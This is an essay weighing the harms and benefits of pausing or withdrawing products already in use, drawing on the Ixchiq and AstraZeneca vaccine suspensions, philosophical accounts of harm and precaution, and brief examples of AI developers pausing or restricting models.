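# The costs of pausing or withdrawing a product already in use when its safety is uncertain

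## What a pause or withdrawal involves

A pause temporarily stops the use or supply of a product while someone examines its safety. Regulators often call this a suspension. A withdrawal removes the product with no plan to bring it back. Regulators and manufacturers have long paused and withdrawn medicines and vaccines, and AI developers now do the same with models that people already use.

Pausing or withdrawing a product protects people from harm it may be causing, but also takes away its benefits. This trade-off arises in two different situations. In the first, a possible danger has appeared but nobody yet knows whether it is real or how large it is, so stopping may save lives or may deprive people of a good product for nothing. In the second, the product works as well as it ever did but something better has arrived. The maker then has to leave its users behind or move them to the replacement,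 and most of what can go wrong happens during that move.

### How a rare harm comes to light

Few people take a new medicine before it goes on sale. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) counted how many people had received at least one dose of each medicine before approval, for 498 medicines the EU approved between 2011 and 2023. The median was 1,787 people for ordinary medicines, 9,772 for vaccines and 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. The median across all medicines fell from about 1,900 in 2011 and has generally stayed below 900 since 2017.

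Take a much more generous case, a trial in which 30,000 people receive a vaccine that seriously injures 1 in every 100,000. The expected number of injuries is 0.3, and the chance that all 30,000 people escape is

(1 − 1/100,000)^30,000 ≈ e^(−0.3) ≈ 0.74.

So about three times out of four, the trial ends without a single case. The chance of seeing no case is even higher if half of the 30,000 participants get a placebo, as is usual. With 15,000 people vaccinated, it is 86%, and the chance of seeing two or more cases is about 1%. A single case would be weak evidence that the vaccine was responsible, since people in a group that size fall ill for many reasons.

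A study that finds no cases still puts an upper limit on the true rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug-safety evidence, describes the usual shortcut, the rule of three: if no event occurs among n people, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 3/n. Zero cases in 30,000 people is therefore compatible with a rate as high as 1 in 10,000, ten times the rate in the example. For 99% confidence the limit is nearly 5/n, which is why *Statistician expert witnesses in agreement on relative hazards* says that ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 to 50,000 people without a single event. For the median ordinary medicine in the count by Bouwman and colleagues, finding no events excludes only rates above about 1 in 600.

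The harm shows up later, if at all, when many more people have used the product. If ten million people receive the vaccine in the example, it injures about 100 of them. (The same arithmetic applies to a fault that an AI system shows once in 100,000 conversations, except that some users go looking for the fault.) Doctors, patients and manufacturers report what they see as adverse events. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, defines an *adverse event* in its glossary as any unwelcome medical event that follows the use of a medicine, whatever its cause. A stroke the week after a vaccination counts, whether or not the vaccine caused it.

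When the reports form a pattern, they may amount to a safety signal, which is information suggesting that a product may cause a harm, not yet confirmed as cause and effect. EMA's *Signal management* notes that an illness the patient already had, or another medicine, could also explain the event. The legal definition, in the EU rules headed *Minimum requirements for the monitoring of data in the Eudravigilance database*, requires "sufficient likelihood to justify verificatory action", which is enough to start an inquiry but well short of proof.

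Most signals lead to minor action or none. The EU's database of suspected side effects, EudraVigilance, received about 1.77 million reports in 2025, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). The agency's staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals for the medicines they monitor. The EU's drug-safety committee assessed 60 signals from EMA and national regulators that had been confirmed, meaning that a reviewer agreed they deserved assessment. Of the 60, 26 led to new wording in the product information, 12 needed only routine monitoring, and 21 were still open at the end of the year. The remaining signal led to a referral, a formal EU review of the product's benefits and risks.

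### From a warning to a withdrawal

Ixchiq, a vaccine made by the French company Valneva, went through the whole range of responses in the United States in under nine months. It protects against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and joint pain. The vaccine contains a weakened live form of the virus, and some recipients, mostly older people, developed an illness much like the disease.

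On 9 May 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended a "pause" in the use of the chikungunya vaccine Ixchiq for people aged 60 and over while they investigated, according to FDA's *IXCHIQ* page. This was a restriction, which limits who may use a product, or how, but leaves it available to others, and younger adults could still get the vaccine. MHRA's *IXCHIQ Chikungunya vaccine* (2025), a notice from the UK medicines regulator, likewise has "temporary suspension" in its title but describes a limit for people aged 65 and over.

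On 6 August the FDA lifted the restriction and relied on a warning instead. A warning, the mildest response, tells doctors and users about a danger and leaves the choice to them. The new label reserved the vaccine for people at high risk of exposure. According to ASCP's *FDA Adjusts Valneva's Chikungunya Vaccine Label, Lifts Pause In Older Adults* (2025), it also described the vaccine as "not advisable" for most US residents travelling abroad, whose risk of catching the virus is low.

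On 22 August, sixteen days after the warning, the FDA imposed a full pause by suspending the vaccine's licence. In its letter to Valneva, the FDA (2025) cited 32 reports of serious adverse events, including 21 hospitalisations and 3 deaths. Four of the reports had arrived after the cut-off for the data behind the August label. The pause was already a step towards withdrawal, because the agency would propose withdrawing the approval unless Valneva asked it within ten working days to hold off. In January 2026 Valneva asked the FDA to revoke the licence, and the agency did so (FDA, 2026).

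The EU had much the same reports but reached a different decision. In May 2025 it too barred the vaccine for older people, those aged 65 and over, and reviewed 28 serious cases, three of them fatal. In July, as EMA's *Ixchiq* (2025) explains, the agency's committees recommended lifting the restriction and reserving the vaccine for people of any age at significant risk of infection. Their reason was that older people, who had suffered most of the serious side effects, are also the people most severely affected by chikungunya itself. In its suspension letter, the FDA based its case on the vaccine's harm alone and did not discuss the illness it prevents. That may explain part of the difference, though four further reports are also a meaningful addition when the total is around thirty.

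Withdrawals are uncommon. *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency* found that a third of alerts led to a restriction and that roughly 5% to 7% of the drugs under alert were withdrawn, usually after several earlier warnings.

### Who can order a stop

The maker can stop selling at any time without anyone's agreement, but a regulator needs legal grounds. Under the rule the FDA used to suspend Ixchiq's licence, the agency must have reasonable grounds to believe that there is a reason to revoke the licence and that it creates a danger to health. In this case, the reason was that the vaccine was not safe for all its intended uses. The FDA's commissioner has delegated the power to suspend a licence to the director of the agency's centre for vaccines and other biological products. The agency notified Valneva by telephone, and from 1:35 that afternoon the company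 could not legally ship the vaccine within the United States. Valneva also had to notify every agent and distributor that had received stock in the previous 60 days. The EU's route is slower because one committee makes a recommendation, a second adopts an opinion, and the European Commission then issues a decision that binds every member state.

Some official pauses are not binding. The American "pause" of May 2025 was a recommendation, so a doctor could have disregarded it for a 70-year-old patient travelling to an area with an outbreak.

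Large purchasers can also stop their own people from using a product that remains available to everyone else. Sekulich (2026), in *Anthropic suspends new AI tools over US government security concerns*, reported for the BBC that the US government had ordered its agencies to stop using the AI developer Anthropic's tools, and that the two sides were in court over the order. A court can forbid a sale or strike down an order that forbids one. A withdrawal can also go further than the order that prompted it. In June 2026, Anthropic responded to a government order about foreign users by switching off its model Claude Fable 5 for every customer.

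### The two sides of the account

The benefit of a pause or withdrawal is that it prevents the injuries the product would have caused had it stayed in use. Nobody can identify the people who benefit, because their injuries never happen. If the safety signal turns out to be false, there is no such benefit.

One cost of a pause or withdrawal is forgone benefit, the good the product would have done while it was unavailable. The people who would have used it bear this loss, and its size depends on what they would actually use instead, which may be nothing. A patient who can switch to an equally good drug loses little, whereas a traveller to a chikungunya outbreak with no other vaccine available has only insect repellent.

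Transition cost is the loss caused by the change itself, such as missed doses, rebound illness or broken software. It falls on existing users and on the clinics or companies that must make new arrangements for them. It grows with reliance, which is how far people or organisations have arranged their treatment, skills or work around a product. Transition cost was almost zero for Ixchiq, because people who have already had the injection lose nothing when the licence ends, but it may be the largest cost when the product is a drug that people take every day.

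Lost confidence is a fall in people's willingness to use the product, or similar ones, after the stop has ended. Most of the harm falls on those who then go without protection, along with the maker and the regulator, whose advice people now trust less. Critics raised this worry in March 2021, when several European countries suspended AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine. A pause could in principle raise confidence instead, if people take it as evidence that somebody is monitoring the product's safety.

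Regulators are more likely to notice the possible harms of a product than the harms of withdrawing it. An illness after a vaccination may be reported to EudraVigilance with a date and a diagnosis, but when someone catches the disease because the vaccine was unavailable, the case looks like any other case of that disease. Unless someone estimates how many such cases there are, regulators will tend to base their decision on the reported illnesses after vaccination.

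### Products that nobody has yet

Withdrawing a product already in use can disrupt what people have built on it, which declining to release a product does not. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release its new model GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", in the company's words as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Would-be users lost the model's potential benefits, but they had built nothing on it and so faced no transition cost. A developer can also restrict a product from its first day, as Google did that same month when it gave its model Gemini 4 Argon only to a limited group, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

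Development can be halted at an even earlier stage. Valneva gave up its permission to run trials of its chikungunya vaccine, Ixchiq, in the United States, along with its licence to sell it there (Valneva, 2026). The FDA had already put the trial programme on hold because of a newly reported serious adverse event abroad (ContagionLive, *Valneva Withdraws its IND and BLA for its Chikungunya Vaccine*, 2026). When a trial is halted, current patients lose little beyond their places in it. Later patients lose more, because they go without the benefit of whatever the trial would have shown.

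With AI, the stages are more visibly separate. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of training for its next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The announcement did not withdraw any existing model from customers. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called the training delay a proactive step and said that no particular safety or security risk had prompted it. He still opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because of the benefits he expects from it. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes him calling such a stop "both infeasible and undesirable". Those benefits should be counted as forgone benefits, but they are much harder to estimate than those of a product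 with a record of use.

The boundary between withdrawing a product and never offering it is not always sharp. Britain's age limit on the vaccine Ixchiq was in place before it went on sale there on 18 June 2025. Older Britons therefore never had access to it, while older Americans lost access after more than a year, but the two groups were then equally unprotected.

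## Is taking a product away a harm?

Nearly everyone counts the injuries that a vaccine causes as harms. The argument for also counting the disease that people catch because a vaccine is no longer available runs as follows:

1. A stop leaves some people worse off than they would have been.
2. Making people foreseeably worse off is harming them.
3. Harms count whether they come from acts or from omissions.
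4. So the stop is a harm, and whoever orders it should weigh it against the harm it prevents.

Critics have attacked all three premises.

### Who ends up worse off

Suspending a vaccine may leave nobody worse off if the clinic has an equally good one in stock. Pugh, Wilkinson and colleagues (2022) accept this in *Vaccine suspension, risk, and precaution in a pandemic*, their study of the AstraZeneca vaccine suspensions of March 2021, which followed reports of rare blood clots. But they argue that vaccine was scarce at the time, so suspending one would predictably delay protection for some people even where other vaccines were available.

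The product may also be as dangerous as people fear, in which case stopping it does more good than harm. The premise allows for this, because it is only about *some* people. If a vaccine would kill 20 people and save 10 others, regulators should withdraw it, even though the 10 will die without it. So the premise is nearly always true, but it applies to justified stops as well as mistaken ones.

### Worse off than what?

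The claim that making people worse off harms them rests on the counterfactual comparative account, the most popular philosophical account of harm. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, defines an event as harmful overall for a person if and only if it makes things go worse for that person, on the whole, than they would otherwise have gone.

To judge whether an act harms someone, we compare how they fare with how they would have fared otherwise, not with how they were before. In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, Immerman explains why with the case of a patient in steady decline. Treatment slows the decline, but the patient is still sicker afterwards than before. A before-and-after comparison would imply that the doctor had harmed the patient, when the treatment actually helped.

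The counterfactual comparative account seems to turn every failure to help into a harm. Robin would be better off if Batman gave him a new set of golf clubs, so by this test Batman harms Robin by not giving him any. *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (Klocksiem, 2022) treats cases like this as one of the most serious challenges to the account. A drug company that withdraws a drug could defend itself as Batman could, by saying that it has merely stopped providing a benefit.

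Suppose a drug raises a patient's health from 50 to 70 on some scale, and her health falls back to 50 when she can no longer get it. She is 20 points worse off than if the supply had continued, but no worse off than if the drug had never been invented. If stopping the drug causes a rebound that takes her down to 45, she is worse off on either comparison.

Immerman argues that the right baseline is a neutral one, in which the agent neither helps nor harms. In one of his examples, a man chokes another in a rage. Without his anger management training, the attacker would have dismembered him. The victim is better off than he would otherwise have been, but the choking obviously harmed him. Immerman proposes treating doing nothing as the neutral case, so an action harms a person when inaction would have left that person better off.

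Under this proposal, whether stopping sales of a drug harms the patient depends on who stops them. If a regulator does nothing, the company keeps selling and the patient stays at 70, so an order that takes her to 50 harms her. If the company does nothing, it makes no drug and she is at 50 anyway, so a company that withdraws its drug is helping her less, not harming her.

That seems too lenient to a company that has made promises. A shop clerk who refuses to hand over golf clubs that a customer has already paid for harms the customer. We could account for this by measuring harm against what the company owes its users. But then we couldn't argue that the company owes them continued supply *because* stopping would harm them, since calling that a harm would already assume that the company owes them supply.

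I doubt there is a single correct baseline. In *Harm and Causation*, Northcott treats harm as relative to a contrast, so no single baseline is needed. On this view, the withdrawal harms the patient compared with continued supply, but not compared with a world in which the drug never existed. Continued supply is the relevant comparison for someone deciding whether to stop, because they can choose to continue but can't choose a world without the drug.

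### Doing harm and allowing it

Even if a lost benefit is a harm, it may be a less weighty one. According to the doctrine of doing and allowing, doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Woollard's *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* illustrates this with a rescuer who is driving two badly injured men to hospital. On the way she passes a third man, trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. If she stops to free him, the other two will die. It seems permissible for her to drive on, but not to push a boulder onto him to clear the road, although in both cases one man dies and two live.

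Rachels, in *Killing and Starving to Death*, maintains that letting someone die is just as bad as killing them. His best-known argument compares two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Jones seems no better than Smith. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out a reply by the philosopher Warren Quinn, who takes the doctrine that doing harm is worse than allowing it to be about how strong a justification each needs. Neither man has any justification, so they can be equally wicked even if killing usually needs a stronger one. I find this defence of the doctrine convincing, and it is relevant here because a regulator has to justify its decisions.

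When a regulator halts the use of a product, does the regulator do harm or allow it? Ordering the halt is clearly an act, but the disease makes people ill, and the regulator did not start the disease. In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993), McMahan examines cases of this kind, in which someone removes aid or protection that is keeping another person alive.

In McMahan's main example, a person jumps from a burning building and a firefighter has put a self-standing net below. If the jumper's enemy takes the net away, the enemy kills him. If the firefighter moves the net to catch two other people, McMahan thinks the firefighter merely lets the jumper die. He says the same about respirators. An enemy who sneaks in and switches one off kills the patient, while a doctor who switches it off with official approval lets the patient die. In a third case, you learn that your accountant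 has misunderstood you and is about to give a tenth of your income to save people in a poor village. If you telephone to stop him, you have acted, but you have not killed the villagers.

Under McMahan's test, as the Stanford Encyclopedia reports it, removing a barrier counts as merely allowing harm if the person who removes it also provided it, and if the barrier either needs something further from that person or is not yet working. The firefighter's net needs nothing further, but it meets the second condition because it has not yet caught anyone.

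By this test, a company that stops making a daily drug allows its patients to fall ill, because each month's protection needs a new supply. A developer that switches off an AI model running on its own computers likewise allows any harm that follows. A regulator that forbids a willing company to sell looks more like the stranger who takes someone else's net, though with far better motives. A health service that pauses its own vaccination programme withdraws its own aid. The FDA's suspension of Ixchiq's licence and Valneva's later surrender of it might be classified differently under this test, though travellers were equally unprotected after each.

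Persson and Savulescu (2005), in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, argue that McMahan has let his moral views shape what should be a factual distinction. He counts aid as needing something further from the provider if it uses resources that "properly belong" to the provider, which is already a judgement about rights. They think switching off a life-support machine does cause death but can be permissible, and they call it absurd that we might be forbidden to withdraw aid we were free never to supply.

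In one of their cases, a machine gives a dying patient a drug to which his body has fully adapted, so withdrawing it would kill him by shock. The doctors find that the drug is not prolonging his life and that he is about to slip into a coma and die of his disease without waking. Switching off the machine at that moment would kill him by shock instead, but he would lose no conscious life. Persson and Savulescu conclude that killing is not always harder to justify than letting die. The case is artificial, but it shows that a withdrawal can create a danger of its own, which McMahan's net and respirator examples leave out.

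### Withdrawing and withholding treatment

Doctors face a practical version of this dispute when they withdraw life-sustaining treatment. On what Bronner (2018) calls the Standard View, the doctor lets the patient die and does not kill them. In *Two Ways to Kill a Patient*, Bronner defends this view, with qualifications, by distinguishing two senses of killing. A separate question is whether withdrawing a treatment needs a better reason than not starting it.

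Dominic Wilkinson and Julian Savulescu, in *A Costly Separation Between Withdrawing and Withholding Treatment in Intensive Care* (2014), argue that if it is ethical to withhold a treatment, it is ethical to withdraw the same treatment in the same circumstances. Many doctors disagree in practice. They will refuse a scarce intensive-care bed to a new patient but will not take one from a patient who already has it.

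The doctors' view has some merit, because a patient already on treatment may have given up other options and may suffer from the change itself. But those are differences in circumstances, so someone who accepts the equivalence can still give them full weight.

Rejecting the equivalence would also affect what regulators approve. Pugh and colleagues point out that approving a vaccine early in an emergency may save more lives if it works, but makes regulators more likely to have to withdraw it later because of dangers the trials missed. If withdrawal were a special wrong, regulators would have a reason to approve fewer products, and patients would wait longer for good ones.

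### The vaccination experiments

People's reluctance to cause harm by acting may be a mistake. In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) call it omission bias, the tendency to prefer harmful omissions to equally or less harmful acts. They tested for it in four experiments with students.

In the first, 53 undergraduates read about a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents it completely but kills some children itself. The researchers asked how many vaccine deaths the government should tolerate in a compulsory programme. Vaccination reduces total deaths as long as the vaccine kills no more than 9 in 10,000. Only 9% of the students accepted a risk that high, and 23% would tolerate no risk. When the researchers said that the vaccine would kill only children whom the disease would have killed anyway, 47% accepted the maximum. Raising the price of the vaccine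 fivefold made no difference. Some of the low answers may reflect dislike of compulsion, since some students who gave them also objected to forcing parents.

In the second experiment, students also considered whether to vaccinate a child of their own against a disease that killed 10 in 10,000. The average student would do so as long as the vaccine killed no more than about 5.5 in 10,000. The limit for a law requiring vaccination was about 5.8, which was not significantly different. When the deaths came from the vaccine failing to work, the students accepted about 7.1 for their own child.

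Ritov and Baron also told the students that 100 children in every 10,000 were susceptible to dying from the vaccine, but that no test could identify them. This did not change the overall risk, but the average for a student's own child fell to about 4.4. A similar statement about susceptibility to the disease had no effect. The third experiment, with 30 students, confirmed this pattern.

In the fourth, 40 students named the number of disease deaths that would persuade them to vaccinate. For a vaccine that killed 10 in 100,000, the average answer was 2,584. The students could give any number, so a few extreme answers could account for much of that average.

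Later work casts doubt on how common the reluctance is. *Omission bias in vaccination decisions* reports a study of 103 students and 192 other adults in which a clear majority of each group chose to vaccinate when the risks of disease and vaccine were balanced. It also disputes whether such reluctance would be a bias even if it existed.

On that last point, Ritov and Baron offer an argument as well as data. If you must either kill 5 people or let 10 die, all drawn at random from the same population, everyone in that population is less likely to die if you kill the 5, and so would prefer that you do. Ritov and Baron add that defenders of the distinction between acts and omissions rely on the intuition that is in question.

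I think this argument is strongest for a parent. One child faces both risks, so a parent who refuses a 5-in-10,000 risk from the vaccine and accepts a 10-in-10,000 risk from the disease gives that child worse odds. The argument is weaker for a government, because the children who die from the vaccine may be different from those it saves, and the doctrine of doing and allowing is meant for conflicts between different people. The experiments show how some people choose, but they cannot settle whether a government should treat deaths from the vaccine and deaths from the disease alike.

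It is also unclear which way the bias would push a regulator. A suspension can feel like an act, because it takes something away, or like an omission, because doctors stop injecting people. A regulator who sees it as an omission will tend to suspend too readily.

### Precaution and its costs

Pugh and colleagues distinguish uncertain risks, the kind that a safety signal raises, from known ones. While regulators investigate an uncertain risk, they must decide whether people may keep exposing themselves to it. Once evidence has established the risk, regulators must decide what lasting limits, if any, to place on the product.

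The countries that suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine during the investigation acted in the spirit of the precautionary principle. The Wingspread version calls for protective measures against threats to health or the environment "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". It places the burden of proof on those who want an activity to go ahead.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Suspending a vaccine also threatens people's health, so the principle forbids both the vaccine and its suspension. The principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some of the dangers and overlook others.

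The best defence of the precautionary principle narrows it. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner argues for choosing the option with the least bad worst case, but only when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face alternatives with unacceptable outcomes. These conditions avoid Sunstein's objection, but they also mean that the principle does not apply to many pauses and withdrawals. It might apply to pausing a vaccine that has a plentiful substitute, but not to pausing one during a pandemic when vaccine is scarce, because the pause then has a terrible worst case too.

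Pugh and colleagues reach much the same conclusion about what they call simple precaution, the rule that avoiding vaccine injuries always takes priority over the benefits of vaccination, however large. They reject it because a week without vaccination is another week at risk from Covid-19. To estimate the cost of a delay they propose asking:

- how many people will wait longer for a vaccine, including any who lose confidence in it
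- how likely those people are to die if infected (about 0.3% for unvaccinated people aged 55 to 59, and 8.3% for those over 80)
- how common the virus is (across Europe at the time of the suspensions, from 15 to 1,521 cases per 100,000 people)
- how many people have had one dose and are waiting for the second.

The same suspension could therefore cost far more in one country than in another.

### Three policies for a risky vaccine

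People often judge a vaccine by comparing the chance of dying from it with the chance of dying from the disease. Pugh and colleagues point out that this ignores how well the vaccine works. Suppose someone has a 40% chance of dying from a disease and a vaccine carries a 30% risk of death. The comparison favors the vaccine, but if the vaccine prevents a fraction *e* of the disease deaths, it lowers the person's risk of dying from the disease by 0.40 × *e*, which exceeds 0.30 only if *e* is above 75%. Pugh and colleagues therefore use a direct benefit score, the expected benefit to the recipient minus the expected harm.

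The Winton group estimated how many intensive-care admissions AstraZeneca's vaccine would prevent per 100,000 people over 16 weeks, assuming that it was 80% effective at every age.

| Age | Blood clots caused | Admissions prevented, low exposure to the virus | Admissions prevented, high exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 6.9 |
| 60–69 | 0.2 | 14.1 | 127.7 |

If a blood clot is about as bad as a hospital admission, the vaccine's risks outweighed its benefits only for young adults when little virus was circulating.

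A government could allow a vaccine for a group only if its direct benefit score passes some threshold. The obvious threshold is zero, because a vaccine with a negative score does its recipients more harm than good. A cautious government could set a higher threshold, or require even the lowest plausible estimate of the score to pass. The drawback is that this policy is paternalistic. It would prevent a young person from accepting a small net risk to avoid infecting a frail grandparent, which may be a reasonable choice.

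Another policy counts the total benefit, including infections prevented in other people. It could allow a vaccine that does young people slightly more harm than good, if vaccinating them protects enough older people. Utilitarians may accept this, and so may libertarians who think people should be free to take risks for others. Critics reply that the policy uses some people as a mere means to benefit others, or that people cannot make an informed choice when the risks are so uncertain.

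The remaining policy is a hybrid. It allows a vaccine straight away if the direct benefit to a group is large enough. A vaccine that falls short is still allowed if it passes both a lower threshold for direct benefit and a threshold for total benefit. The lower threshold limits how much risk people may bear for the sake of others. Pugh and colleagues do not endorse any of the three policies, but expect the hybrid to win the widest support.

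The paper concludes that if the vaccine's benefits exceeded its risks at every age, as EMA maintained, and alternatives were scarce, none of the three policies supported keeping it completely suspended in mid-2021. That conclusion depends on where the thresholds are set, and the paper gives no figure for any of them. It also notes that a sufficiently cautious version of the hybrid would have ruled out the vaccine for everyone. I think the framework is a good list of what to count but much less useful for reaching a decision.

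### Giving weight to lost benefits

Someone who thinks that lost benefits are not harms can still give them weight. Under the doctrine of doing and allowing, harm we do is harder to justify than harm we allow, but harm we allow still counts. The rescuer's reason for driving on, for example, is that two people will die if she stops. McMahan himself found it hard to believe that how someone brings about an outcome could matter more than the whole of a human life. Governments are also responsible for their citizens' health, whether or not lost benefits count as harms.

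We can put the disagreement as a number. Let *H* be the serious injuries a product causes and *B* the equally serious ones it prevents, and let *w* be the weight of a prevented injury relative to a caused one. Keeping the product is better when

*w* × *B* > *H*.

The weight *w* given to a harm allowed, relative to a harm caused, is 1 for someone who sees no difference between the two and 0 under simple precaution. The average student in Ritov and Baron's second experiment accepted about 5.5 vaccine deaths to prevent 10 deaths from the disease, which implies a weight of roughly 0.55.

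If we use the Winton figures and again treat a clot as equal to an admission, the vaccine's benefits outweigh its harms for people in their sixties at low exposure unless *w* is below about 1/70. For people in their twenties, the threshold is about 1/6 at high exposure, while at low exposure the harms outweigh the benefits even if *w* is 1. So in these cases the student's weight of 0.55 leads to the same decisions as full weight, and the patient's age and how much virus is circulating matter much more than whether we call a lost benefit a harm.

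## Benefits lost while a product is unavailable

Within weeks of the European suspensions of AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine in March 2021, researchers published estimates of the lost benefit. Their task was easier than usual because they could count both the vaccine's harm and its benefit in deaths.

### The AstraZeneca suspensions

In early March 2021, doctors in several European countries reported blood clots, some of them fatal, in people who had recently had the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine. Denmark stopped using it on 11 March, and Norway and Iceland followed the same day. Germany, France, Italy and Spain stopped on 15 March, while Britain kept using it. Faranda, Alberti and colleagues (2021) report in *Interrupting vaccination policies can greatly spread SARS-CoV-2 and enhance mortality from COVID-19* that there were then a few dozen suspected cases among about 5 million vaccinated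 Europeans, and that nobody had shown the vaccine was responsible. Italian authorities were already investigating health workers for manslaughter because they had vaccinated people who later died, which probably made officials less willing to wait for better data.

When EMA's drug-safety committee reported on 18 March, about 20 million people in the UK and the European Economic Area had received the AstraZeneca vaccine. The committee had reviewed 7 cases of clots in multiple blood vessels and 18 of clots in the veins that drain the brain, according to the Cyprus Press and Information Office's *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021). *Coronavirus benefits of COVID-19 vaccine AstraZeneca still outweigh the risks*, from the Belgian medicines regulator (FAMHP), reports that the committee rejected the suspicion that the vaccine made blood clots in general more common, but left open the possibility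 that it might very rarely cause clots together with a shortage of platelets, the blood cells that help blood to clot. The committee judged that the benefits outweighed the risks even if the vaccine did cause these rare cases.

France, Germany and Italy resumed vaccination on 19 March, but France limited the vaccine to people aged 55 and over. Sweden resumed a few days later for those aged 65 and over. At the end of March Germany restricted routine use to people aged 60 and over, and in April Italy recommended the same. Denmark and Norway never resumed.

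The narrower suspicion proved right. Healio's *European regulators say blood clots ‘very rare side effect’ of AstraZeneca vaccine* (2021) reported that on 7 April EMA said the unusual clots should be listed as a very rare side effect. By then the EU's database held 222 reports among about 34 million recipients, or 1 in 153,000. That was roughly five times the rate in the March review, probably partly because doctors now knew what to look for. The suspensions therefore responded to a real danger, and the question is whether the days without vaccine did more harm than they prevented.

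### Counting the deaths from missed doses

Faranda and colleagues tried to answer that for France and Italy with a standard epidemic model that divides the population into four groups: susceptible, exposed (carrying the virus but not yet infectious), infected and recovered. Each simulated day has the following steps.

1. Susceptible people catch the virus, in proportion to how many people are infected.
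2. About 27% of the exposed become infectious, so incubation takes around four days on average.
3. About 37% of the infected recover, so the average infection lasts a little under three days.
4. The country gives 100,000 vaccine doses. A dose works 59% of the time, and a susceptible person for whom it works moves straight to the recovered group.
5. Deaths equal 1.5% of the people infected that day.

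The model's rates fluctuate randomly, so the researchers ran it 1,000 times for each scenario, with each run covering 500 days, and averaged the results. To simulate a pause, they set vaccination to zero for a number of days and then restarted it at the old rate. The starting reproduction number, which is the number of people one infected person would infect if everybody were susceptible, was 1.16 for Italy and 1.02 for France.

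| Length of pause | Extra Covid-19 deaths, Italy | Extra Covid-19 deaths, France |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 260 ± 50 | 130 ± 20 |
| 7 days | 790 ± 90 | 160 ± 30 |
| 14 days | 1,700 ± 500 | 430 ± 70 |
| 500 days | 9,000 ± 3,000 | 1,200 ± 400 |

Italy loses more lives because its epidemic had more momentum. Someone who misses a dose may infect others, who infect others in turn, and a later dose cannot undo those infections. When the researchers simulated doubling the vaccination rate after the pause, for as many days as the pause had lasted, the extra deaths fell by only about half.

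The estimate of clotting deaths on the other side of the comparison is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes six cases per million vaccinations, all caused by the vaccine and all fatal. At 100,000 doses a day, this gives 0.6 deaths a day, or about 300 over the 500 days it would take to vaccinate the rest of the country. The total would be about 100 if 30% of cases were fatal, and about 15 if 5% were.

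On the worst-case assumption, 500 days of vaccination in France would cause 300 clotting deaths, or about 4 every seven days. A seven-day pause would lead to 160 deaths, which should be compared with those 4 rather than with the full 300. The pause would therefore lead to about 40 deaths in France for each clotting death it prevented, and nearly 190 in Italy.

The pessimistic estimate assumed 6 deaths per million recipients, which has proved high enough, partly by luck. The researchers had ordinary deep vein thrombosis in mind, but the real side effect was a different and rarer condition. Reports to early April imply about 6.5 cases per million, and 18 of the first 86 cases were fatal, which works out to about 1.4 deaths per million.

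Faranda and colleagues' estimates of Covid-19 deaths are much less reliable. In the article, the simulation for Italy starts with 200,000 infected people, but in the published code it starts with 20,000. At a death rate of 1.5% a day, these figures give 3,000 and 300 deaths on the first day. Italy was then recording several hundred deaths a day, so the results presumably come from the lower figure. The estimated deaths in France also rise unevenly, by 130 in the first three days of a pause and only 30 in the next four, which looks like random noise in the simulations. Faranda and colleagues call their results order-of-magnitude estimates.

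The model's most important assumption is that there is only one vaccine. Its 100,000 doses a day stand for a country's whole vaccination campaign, so a pause stops every injection. France and Italy kept using the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines. If AstraZeneca supplied a quarter of the doses, Italy's pause of about four days would have caused about 100 deaths instead of nearly 400. That is still far more than the single clotting death, at most, that the pause could have prevented, but the difference would be smaller still if clinics had spare doses of another vaccine.

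### When another vaccine is on its way

On 29 March 2021, Canada's advisory committee on immunisation recommended against giving AstraZeneca's vaccine to people under 55, and British Columbia paused its vaccination programme for front-line workers. In the two weeks to 11 April, the province received 246,700 doses of the vaccine, enough to give every front-line worker still waiting a first dose. *Vaccination of Front-Line Workers with the AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine* (Adibi, Mozafarihashjin and Sadatsafavi, 2021), a preprint without peer review, compared using those doses at once with asking the workers to wait for an mRNA vaccine (the type that Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna make). Nobody had linked the mRNA vaccines to these clots.

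The researchers assumed that both types of vaccine were 80% effective against severe disease and 60% effective at preventing transmission, and that everyone would be offered a first dose by 1 July. So the workers who waited would lose weeks of protection but would eventually be just as well protected.

With a reproduction number of 1.35, using the AstraZeneca doses at once prevented about 45,800 infections, 811 hospital admissions and 127 deaths by October. The expected number of clotting deaths from giving each person two doses was 0.67, or 2 using the Canadian committee's more pessimistic figures. Even with a replacement available weeks later, using the doses at once was therefore better than waiting, at least for the province as a whole.

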